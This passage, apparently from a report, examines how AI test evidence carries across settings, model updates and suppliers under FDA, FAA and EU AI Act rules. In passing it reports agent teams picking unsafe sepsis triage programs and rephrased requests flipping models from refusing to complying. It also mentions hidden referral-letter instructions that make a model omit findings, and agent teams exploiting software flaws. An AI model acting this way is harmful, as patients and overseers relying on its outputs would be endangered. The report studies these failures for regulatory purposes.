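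Better evidence about transfer comes from a study of the Epic sepsis model in nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The hospitals' separate results, which Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In very sick patients, sepsis may be hard to distinguish from their other illnesses.

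Patel and colleagues also combined the results of 22 studies of Epic's models. The sepsis model, with a pooled AUC of 0.65, fell short of Epic's figures, as did the models for readmission and end-of-life care. A model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate did about as well as Epic had reported, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.80. But its results ranged from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 among surgical patients at one hospital, so a hospital that relied on Epic's average could still have badly misjudged the model's accuracy for its own patients.

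Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same systems. All four had fine-tuned the model first, so the study can't show how it performs without fine-tuning.

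Even after this tuning, hospitals needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60 per cent, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. At Michigan the model also couldn't give a reliable score in time for 30 per cent of patients with sepsis, because they met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic's method of building and tuning a model seems to have carried over much better than any particular threshold.

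### Changes in wording and setup

A language model's results can change even when the task stays the same. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a paper by Stanovsky and colleagues, including Perl, on requests for harmful help. Small changes in phrasing or format made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 per cent.

Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests in a developer's test. By the 3/*n* rule, it complies with fewer than 0.3 per cent of such requests. If an integrator's different wording changed 5 per cent of the answers, the model would comply with 50 of the same 1,000 requests. A model that refuses everything may well be less sensitive to wording than that. Still, the error from wording can easily be larger than the error from a limited sample, and the usual margin of error doesn't include the error from wording.

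Integrators routinely change the wording of requests to the model. The CV company writes its own instructions and adds a job description, and neither was in the developer's tests. The developer could make its results more useful by testing many versions of each request and publishing the range of scores as well as the average.

A physical setting can change the results further. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for certifying robots, summarises tests that Google DeepMind ran on models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every model broke safety constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when it had to combine what it saw with the limits of a particular robot's body. The models did better when they only had to understand risks described in text. Newer models may break fewer constraints, but a good score on written questions would still be weak evidence about a robot.

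### From one agent to a team

An integrator can also combine several copies of a model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine on the same programming jobs. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers tried five Claude models and ran most combinations about 30 times.

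In one job, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, because treating even 27 of the 100 test patients brings the average to $1,445, so no program could meet both targets.

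Teams chose less safely than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Another task was to build a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A regulator who used either result to predict the other would have been wrong.

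Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. The coders stuck to their own parts, so teams were less likely to run the whole program and notice that it missed patients. When an agent did notice, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap in the sepsis job, but much less in the recommender job.

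The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting it, with permission to change anybody's code. Peer review didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. With the remedy, teams came close to single agents on both jobs, except that Opus 4.6 teams were still 8 points behind on the recommender.

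These gaps are probably larger than usual. Earlier research had found that teams did worse on both jobs, and the targets forced a conflict that many real projects don't have. When the researchers had agents write consulting proposals, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but small with most of the other models. They also tested only Claude models. But the study shows that evidence about a single agent can fail to carry over to a team even when the model is identical. An approval based on such evidence would need to list "one agent working alone" among its assumptions of use.

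Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the same point about vehicles and robots, where a model's output passes through several other parts before the machine moves. They propose a written contract for each part. A pedestrian detector's contract, for example, would state the lighting and camera quality the detector needs and the longest delay it may cause. The detector would also have to report "unknown" when those conditions fail, so that the rest of the system can respond. This resembles the FAA's table of assumptions for reusable software, with the advantage that the system can check some of the assumptions while it runs. The proposal is still a research agenda, and writing a contract for everything a language model might do would be much harder than for a pedestrian detector.

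### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose a more formal, two-stage procedure for showing what a test result covers. They complain that laws such as the AI Act require safety without setting a limit on how often a system may fail.

In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest failure rate it will accept, and ε, the range of input variation the system must handle, such as a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, because it is a decision about how much risk society will tolerate, and engineers can't make it alone.

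In the second stage, the developer measures the system:

1. It draws a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images in which the model correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. It makes many random variations of each image within ε and runs them through the model.
3. For each variation, it records the highest score that the model gives to any wrong answer.
4. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do.
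5. From the curve, it calculates how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure.
6. It averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an integrator or an outside assessor could run it too. Anyone could also repeat it with the same δ and ε, which is an advantage over a file of written procedures.

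The certificate gives an upper bound, at a stated level of confidence, on how often random variations within ε will turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It doesn't cover images that the model already gets wrong, because the sample leaves them out. It also doesn't cover inputs outside ε, deliberate attacks or unfair treatment of particular groups. For example, if ε included only glare, the certificate doesn't apply to images that an integrator's cameras take in fog.

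The calculation in step 5 also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. When the researchers introduced typing errors into text for language models, the scores often didn't follow one, even after the transformation, and in those cases the formal guarantee doesn't hold. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact counts when the two were compared. That error is small when the model fails on 5 or 6 per cent of variations, as it did there, but it is 17 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

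The margin in step 6 causes a bigger problem for rare failures. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error, which requires about ln(1/α)/(2*t*²) images for a margin of *t* at confidence 1 − α. For a margin of 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, that is about 150 million images, compared with 30,000 under the 3/*p* rule. In their example of an automatic braking system, they set δ at one in a billion and suggest 99 per cent confidence. The margin alone would then require about 2.3 billion billion images, so Butler and Finelli's argument still applies to the procedure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, and they give no measured results for the braking system.

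The method could still be useful for moderate failure rates in image recognition. A regulator could approve it once and set δ for each kind of product. Each integrator would then choose ε to match its own conditions and run the test. Under the AI Act, the result would be evidence for the technical file. It would give a presumption of compliance only if a cited harmonised standard adopted the method.

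### Evidence that stays with the model

Failure rates depend heavily on the setting, but some facts about a model don't. If the developer trained it mostly on English text, that is true in every product that uses it. Known faults also carry over as warnings. Once one integrator finds that the model drops negatives, the others know to test for it.

The case for carrying evidence over is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If specialists get a model to plan a workable attack on a power grid, every product built on that model contains the ability, even if the product blocks such requests. Twenty integrators using the model don't need to repeat the specialists' work. Eide and Holt make the general claim that capability does not change with context, but authorization does.

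They assert this without testing it, and their own definition of capability includes the robot's hardware and current state, which vary between products. The claim is sound for abilities that testers have found but weaker for abilities they looked for and didn't find, because an integrator may add tools, fine-tune the model or combine it with others. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research in which people combined two individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably alone. They also cite work in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

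A developer can partly solve this by testing the model in the most powerful setup it can build, with tools, fine-tuning and several agents. If the model still can't plan the attack, it is unlikely to manage it inside a CV-ranking service with none of those things. This evidence carries over from a stronger setup to a weaker one, but not the other way round. It also loses value over time, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after testing ends.

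## Keeping an approval valid when the software changes

Evidence about a model can also lose its value as soon as the developer replaces the model. Aviation authorities, the FDA and the EU all handle changes in roughly the same way. Someone identifies exactly what changed, works out what else the change could affect, and repeats the tests for those parts. The company or the regulator then decides whether the existing approval still applies.

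Working out what a change could affect saves the most effort, but it is also the riskiest approach. If the radiology company changes the font on its screens, it can reasonably skip retesting the language model, but if it changes the code that shortens long patient histories before they reach the model, it has to retest the draft reports, even though the model is the same. Engineers can trace such connections through ordinary code. But retraining a neural network can adjust weights throughout it, so a company that retrains a model to fix one fault can't be certain that any part of the model's behaviour will stay the same.

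### Changed tools and components in aviation

For aircraft software tools, DO-330 lets a company reuse the evidence for an unchanged tool and requires an impact analysis for a changed one. If only the user's machines change, the user can handle the change without the developer. Pothon explains that the user shows that the machines on which the developer tested the tool are still representative, and checks whether the user's acceptance tests are still valid.

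The rule for airborne software is stricter, because an acceptance letter never covers a changed component. Under the FAA's guidance on reusable components, the developer can get the new version accepted only as part of another certification project.

A change doesn't require repeating all the work. The impact analysis traces the change through the requirements, design, code and tests, and checks for effects on timing, memory and the barriers between programs. The FAA's examples of effects that could make a change unsafe include leaving less than 5 per cent of the memory or less than 10 per cent of the processing time spare. An integrator that changes the component without the developer's help becomes responsible for all the objectives that apply to it. If the FAA issues a safety order on any system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status.

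These procedures start when somebody wants to make a particular change. American medical regulation also lets a company get permission for changes it hasn't made yet.

### Predetermined change control plans

A US device maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA suggested reviewing some changes in advance, together with the device. According to Covington, it authorised the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before it had explicit authority to do so. Congress granted that authority in December 2022 through section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval for a change consistent with an authorised plan.

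The agency's final guidance on plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA reissued it in August 2025, and the FDA's summary of the new version describes the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It also states how often the maker expects to make them, and whether every hospital will get the same update.
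- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from more models of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

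The maker should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it, because small losses could add up. If every update could be 2 percentage points less accurate than the last, a device updated four times a year could lose 8 points in that year without failing a test. If a version misses a pass mark because of the planned change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version.

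Makers have to follow the protocol as well as the list. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the protocol's. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop sales. The reissued guidance includes a flowchart to help makers decide when a change still needs a submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

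One device with such a plan is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the plan along with the original device through a De Novo request, and the company later updated the diagnostic model under that plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. Before release, the company also had to show that the new version was non-inferior to the old one (not worse by more than a set margin) in each subgroup.

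Most AI devices don't have a plan. Almarie and colleagues found one for 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 per cent. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. The CV company probably wouldn't need one if it moved its service to a faster database, even if it had never planned the move.

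Under Article 43, the provider of a system that keeps learning after sale plans the changes, and their effect on performance, at the time of the initial assessment. The provider describes both in the technical file, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. Article 43 mentions only systems that keep learning, but the definition in Article 3 is broader, so a provider could probably also plan to replace one fixed model with another.

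This is close to the American plan, except that the FDA reviews that plan before the device goes on sale. The CV company assesses itself, so it can write its list of planned changes without showing it to anyone outside the company. It would have to defend the list only if an authority later asked for the file.

An employer that substantially modifies the CV service itself, perhaps by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's obligations. The FAA treats integrators that alter a component in much the same way.

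### A hosted model that changes four times a year

Suppose the radiology tool uses a model on the supplier's servers, and the supplier replaces that model every quarter. Three of the year's new models make little difference. The other is better on average but worse for children. The figures here are invented:

| Patients | Share of reports | Correct drafts, old model | Correct drafts, new model |
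|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Children | 10% | 93% | 88% |
| All | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The error rate for children rises from 7 to 12 per cent, but a company that checks only the average would see an improvement.

The company first has to notice that the model has changed. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers get clearance, describes one method. Its author asked the FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced replacement of the model. Such a test should be good at detecting a change, because many answers to the same questions would change at once. It is much less likely to reveal that the model has become worse for children.

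To detect a change in error rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a company needs about this many reports for each version:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a rise from 7 to 12 per cent, that is about 535 children's reports. If the company tests each version on 1,000 reports, only 100 of them from children, it has less than a one in four chance of detecting the problem. (It could manage with fewer if it ran both versions on the same reports.)

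The effect of a small sample therefore depends on how the company words its pass mark. If the new model passes unless it is significantly worse, a small sample favours release. Under a non-inferiority test like Fibresolve's, a small sample makes release harder. With 100 children's reports per version, the margin of error is about 7 points, so even an equally good model would usually fail a test that allows a 3-point drop. The company would then have to collect more data before releasing it.

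The three regimes divide the work differently. Aviation rules don't apply to a radiology tool, but the first row shows what would happen if they did.

| Rules | Who has to notice | Who retests | Must sales stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, accepted component | The integrator, which has to confirm the exact version | The developer and the integrator, guided by an impact analysis | The new version has to wait for acceptance, whatever its scores |
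| FDA, with a plan that covers the change | The device maker | The device maker, following its protocol | The new version can't go out if it misses a pass mark |
| FDA, without a plan | The device maker | The device maker, and the FDA reviews the results | The new version has to wait for the FDA if the change is significant |
| AI Act | The provider | The provider, with a notified body involved because this is a medical device | Only if the change is substantial or the tool no longer complies |

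In all four cases the company can normally keep selling the old version if it still has access to it. If the supplier has already switched every customer to the new model, the tool in hospitals is no longer the one the company tested. Under US law the company would probably have to restore the old model or suspend the product. Under the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw or disable it.

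None of these regimes guarantees protection for the children. In its guidance, the FDA asks how a maker will identify changes in performance for subgroups, but the guidance isn't binding. If the authorised plan set a pass mark only for average accuracy, the maker could release a model that performs worse for children and still follow its plan. A reviewer has to catch this gap when the FDA authorises the plan, because the agency won't review each update.

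### Freezing the version or accepting updates

The simplest way to keep an approval valid is to leave the software unchanged. Aviation companies do this routinely. Two successive versions of the operating system LynxOS-178 were accepted nine years apart, and aircraft could keep using the older one because its supplier had no way to remove it.

A company that uses a hosted model is in a weaker position. It can ask for a fixed version, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions to free up computers for new ones. If the supplier gives six months' notice and the radiology company has no plan that covers the replacement, a typical 510(k) review of about five months would leave only a month to test the new model and write the submission. Submitting every quarterly update would be impractical, since the supplier would usually release another model before the FDA had finished reviewing the last.

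A frozen model also goes without fixes. Suppose someone discovers that hidden text in a referral letter can make the model leave findings out of its report, and the supplier corrects this only in its next model. The company can try to filter out such text, but its frozen model remains vulnerable. Freezing a model forever also may not be legal. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that cybersecurity requirements Congress set in 2022 apply to many AI devices. Makers of these devices need a process for supplying security updates.

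In the United States, a change that only strengthens security usually doesn't need a new submission. If a supplier fixes a weakness by replacing the whole model, the model's other behavior changes too, so the device maker can't skip the submission on those grounds.

Accepting every update brings the fixes but also the model that is worse for children. It is probably better to keep each version fixed, test the next one alongside it and switch only after it passes. The company could skip some releases and keep the previous model ready in case the new one causes trouble. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning to the earlier version. If a supplier hosts the model, the company would need a contract that guarantees advance notice of changes and a period when both versions are available. If the company can run its own copy, it doesn't need those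 guarantees, but it has to secure and maintain the copy itself.

### When a new model can do more than the plan lists

Planning changes in advance works well for a device like Fibresolve. Its input, task and possible answers stay the same, so the company can decide on the tests years ahead. Replacing a language model is harder to plan. A plan to use whatever the supplier releases next doesn't describe a specific change, and the device maker usually can't describe the new model's training data or how the supplier retrained it, both of which belong in the FDA's protocol. The device maker may not even know whether its test cases were in the training data.

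In another of the FDA's invented examples, a company makes software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and it has a plan for retraining the model. The retrained model is as accurate as before, but it can also predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this new ability, but it needs a new submission to do so because its plan contains no method for testing predictions.

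In that example the company noticed the new ability and wanted to claim it, but a company that switches to a new language model may do neither. The new model might start suggesting diagnoses in reports that should only describe the scan, and the company might see no reason to mention this in its marketing. The old tests could all still pass, because nobody wrote one for a fault the earlier model didn't have. The new model can also differ in less obvious ways. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that third-party models may affect what a device refuses to do and how it formats its output.

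A plan could specify the tests and leave the change open, on the reasoning that if the new model passes, it shouldn't matter how the supplier built it. Innolitics has described these plans as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". This approach is reasonable when the product tightly restricts the model. If the radiology tool can only fill in fixed fields, and ordinary code rejects anything else, most new abilities never reach the doctor, and the company can test those that do. For a chatbot that answers any medical question, passing the old tests leaves most of the new model's behaviour unexamined.

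### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raised the option of accepting less certainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This trade becomes more attractive if nobody can plan for the next model or test everything it does. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists some of the methods under consideration, including repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

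Innolitics argues strongly for the trade, which the article's author proposed to an FDA advisory committee in 2024. A study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and it can bankrupt a small company before the company has earned anything. Monitoring continues through every update and catches failures that nobody predicted. The firm's clients would benefit from a lighter review, but the argument is somewhat persuasive, particularly for a product whose model will change within months.

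However, monitoring can be slow, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. Suppose 50 hospitals each use the radiology tool for 200 reports a day, 20 of them on children. If clinicians recheck 5 per cent of the drafts, they see one child's report per hospital per day, so the hospitals together need about 11 days to collect the 535 reports required to detect the new model's higher error rate. By then it has produced about 550 more faulty drafts for children than the old model would have, though radiologists will have corrected some of them. A single hospital would need almost a year and a half, and the supplier would have replaced the model several times before then. The supplier could have found the same problem before release by testing the model on 535 stored reports.

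A more basic difficulty, Lenz argues, is that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how a maker of generative AI should turn its design requirements into pass marks. Without pass marks, nobody can tell when monitoring has found a failure. Current quality rules also require checks after release when the design changes, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks the controls after sale may need new legal authority, a question the FDA deliberately leaves open.

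Many follow-up studies of the drugs approved in 2008 went unfinished, so the trade would be safer if a company automatically lost permission to sell when it stopped reporting results. The FDA could also ask for shadow deployment, one of the methods in its paper, before each switch. The new model would process real cases alongside the old one for a few weeks, without any doctor seeing its drafts. With 50 hospitals, the company would have 1,000 children's reports from each model after one day, and the main cost would be paying experts to read enough of them.

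## Building on a foundation model that someone else supplies

The radiology company can run an old and a new model side by side and count how many drafts each gets wrong. It usually can't find out why they differ, because another company trained both and keeps the details secret. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that makers of devices built on a third party's model often know little about its architecture, training methods or data. The maker is still responsible for the finished device.

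Some of those details would change what the company tests. The supplier may know that its model misreads tables, or that the training data included few children's records. A company that knew this would test the model on tables and children's reports first. Suppliers of reusable aircraft software can use escrow to let the FAA inspect their source code. Escrow would help less here, because an inspector can't learn much from reading a model's weights.

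There are two schemes for passing on what the supplier knows without approving its model. The FDA is considering a confidential file that its own staff would read. The EU's AI Act requires the supplier to give documents to the integrator.

### A confidential file at the FDA

The FDA raised the idea in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026. Suppliers would use the agency's existing Device Master File programme. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares the proposal to an arrangement for drugs. A manufacturer may not want to reveal how it makes its gel capsules, but the FDA needs to know when it assesses a drug that uses them.

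A foundation model's developer, or a platform that offers the model, could choose to submit a file. Hall Render lists what it might contain:

- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- results on healthcare benchmarks, including results for particular groups of patients
- safety guardrails, the availability of audit logs and commitments about updates

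With the supplier's permission, the radiology company would cite the file in its own application. FDA reviewers could read both, but the company wouldn't see the file. If ten device makers used the same model, all ten could cite the same file.

Filing a master file with the FDA would not authorise anything, because the FDA regulates devices, and a general language model has no medical purpose that would make it one. Without an intended use, reviewers could not judge whether the model was safe and effective. According to Innolitics, which quotes the paper at length, the FDA wants to evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not the model alone. The master file would record only what the supplier had submitted, unlike an FAA acceptance letter, which records what evidence the agency has accepted.

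The FDA concedes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers might disclose information to stand out from competitors. That could motivate a supplier that wants medical customers, but one that earns nearly all its money elsewhere may still see little reason to do so.

### A grid for judging risk

The paper also contains a grid for deciding how much evidence a generative device needs. One axis shows how independently a function acts. A function may offer information without pointing to any action (a cardiovascular risk score, for example), direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis shows how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

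In the examples Innolitics reports, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A company can't lower a product's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that clearly points to an action. A product for patients may rank higher than one for doctors, since patients are less able to check the answer. The FDA would consider where a chatbot conversation might realistically lead as well as how it starts.

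The radiology tool acts with little independence, because a doctor corrects and signs every draft. But if both the tool and the doctor miss a bleed in the brain, the harm is as severe as if the tool had acted alone. The tool would probably rate low on independence and high on severity of harm.

Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the grid but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. If a small difference in position led to much heavier requirements, companies might design products to land just on the easier side of a line. The Chamber also objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default, and would rather consider the safeguards between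 a product's output and a clinical decision.

### An examination in two stages

The evidence would come from the competency-based assessment that the FDA is considering. The maker would first run the finished device through benchmarks, meaning large sets of standard tests outside the clinic. The paper proposes ten areas to test, and the maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. For the radiology tool, they might include:

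- whether it expresses doubt when the doctor's notes are ambiguous
- whether it notices an implausible measurement, such as a 4-metre tumour
- whether its drafts stay the same when someone rewords or reorders the input
- whether it works equally well for different groups of patients
- whether hidden instructions in a referral letter can take it outside its task

A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also do badly in the last of these areas.

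Benchmarks can miss problems that arise only when doctors use a device, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA suggests five methods, in increasing order of rigour: running the device on stored cases, running it in shadow mode, testing it with trained actors who play patients, having clinicians judge its work on real cases, and conducting a prospective study, which the FDA doesn't expect for every device. The radiology company doesn't need actors, but it could start with stored reports and then run the tool in shadow mode.

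Many of these outputs have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing them with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the work of a median clinician. The choice matters a lot because about half of radiologists would do at least as well as a tool that only matches the median one.

Grading thousands of drafts is expensive, and the FDA leaves room for another language model to do it if that model is independent and qualified. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, suggests that experts label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model then judge the rest.

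Suppose the radiology tool gets 100 of 10,000 drafts wrong, and the grading model misjudges 5 per cent of the good drafts and 5 per cent of the faulty ones. It flags 95 faulty drafts and 495 good ones, so the tool's error rate appears to be 5.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Experts could estimate the grader's false alarm rate and correct for it, but a sample of 1,000 good drafts would give that rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the error rate the company wants to measure. It would be better for radiologists to read the 590 flagged drafts. They would find 95 of the 100 errors by reading about 6 per cent of the drafts, as long as the grader isn't prone to the same mistakes as the tool.

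Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and doubts that new names will help. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability that nobody has shown. It wants companies to test the specific clinical tasks a device will perform and report where the device is unreliable.

According to Innolitics, the FDA is also open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across devices. If the agency accepted one, it would in effect be approving a test in advance, but every maker would still have to test its own device. If a shared benchmark became public, though, it may enter the next model's training data, and that model could then score well by reproducing memorized answers.

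### What doctors and companies told the FDA

The comment period ended on 19 October. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

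Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). For the radiology tool, the responsible company could be either the seller or the model's supplier. The seller can test the tool on radiology reports but can't inspect the model, while the supplier can inspect the model but can't test the tool on radiology reports.

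The American College of Radiology urged the FDA to use context-dependent risk controls and to monitor devices in clinical practice, according to Targeted News Service's headline for the College's letter. Context-dependent controls suit the radiology tool well, because a draft that a specialist checks at leisure carries less risk than one that a tired junior doctor signs at night.

The Chamber's members include foundation model suppliers, device makers and health systems, so its comments had to suit both the suppliers and their customers. It asked the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came several years later.

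### What the AI Act makes suppliers disclose

In the EU, Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documents to companies that want to build it into their own systems, and to keep those documents up to date. The documents must give the companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own obligations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, three years before the high-risk rules reach medical devices. Suppliers of older models have until August 2027.

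Annex XII sets the minimum content. The supplier has to describe:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it suits
- its acceptable use policy, licence, release date and means of distribution
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions an integrator needs
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier selected and cleaned it

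The list doesn't include test results. Under Annex XI, the supplier must record those in a separate file, which it gives to the AI Office or a national authority on request. An integrator may therefore learn that the model accepts 200,000 words at once without learning how often it overlooks something in the middle of them. The integrator could argue that it needs such figures to have a good understanding of the model's limitations, but the act doesn't specify which figures it is entitled to see.

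Suppliers may also withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information. Several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to answering an integrator's reasonable requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. That commitment may be more useful than Annex XII because the integrator can ask about its own product.

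Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duty if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk. An integrator can at least download such a model and keep that version unchanged. Article 25 exempts suppliers of most open-source components from the written agreement that high-risk systems require, but it doesn't exempt suppliers of general-purpose models. It's unclear how a company would get such an agreement from a developer that just posts its model online.

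### When a customer becomes the provider

The company that develops the radiology tool and sells it under its own name is the provider from the start. Article 25 covers others who become providers later, perhaps without meaning to.

Suppose a hospital buys a general office assistant and sets it up to draft radiology reports. If the new purpose makes the assistant a high-risk system, the hospital becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations. The original seller has to cooperate by supplying documents and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers mustn't turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of sale can therefore free the seller from much of this duty and leave the hospital with little help.

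An integrator could also become the provider of the model itself by modifying it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Few integrators will come close. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100,000 reports, each about 500 tokens (word fragments) long, takes roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3 × 10²⁴, or about 100,000 times as many. The radiology company can fine-tune its model and still count as a customer, but it must document the resulting system.

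When one company develops both the model and the system, it already has all the information. The 2026 amendment generally has the AI Office supervise such systems, so that one authority oversees both the model and the system. The company keeps all its duties for both. The Commission drafted the rule to exclude products covered by the laws in Annex I, so a radiology tool from the model's developer should stay with the medical device authorities.

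The radiology company and its supplier answer to different authorities. If a national authority investigates the tool and can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to provide what it considers relevant. The radiology company has no similar right to request information from the AI Office.

### The radiology tool under both schemes

| | FDA master file (proposed) | AI Act documents |
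|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier have to provide it? | No | Yes, except for some open models |
| Who reads it? | FDA reviewers | The integrator, with a fuller file for authorities |
| Origin of the training data | Probably | In general terms |
| Known faults | Probably | Enough for a good understanding |
| Results for groups such as children | Probably | Not on the required list |
| Warning before the model changes | Possibly, as a commitment | Not on the required list |

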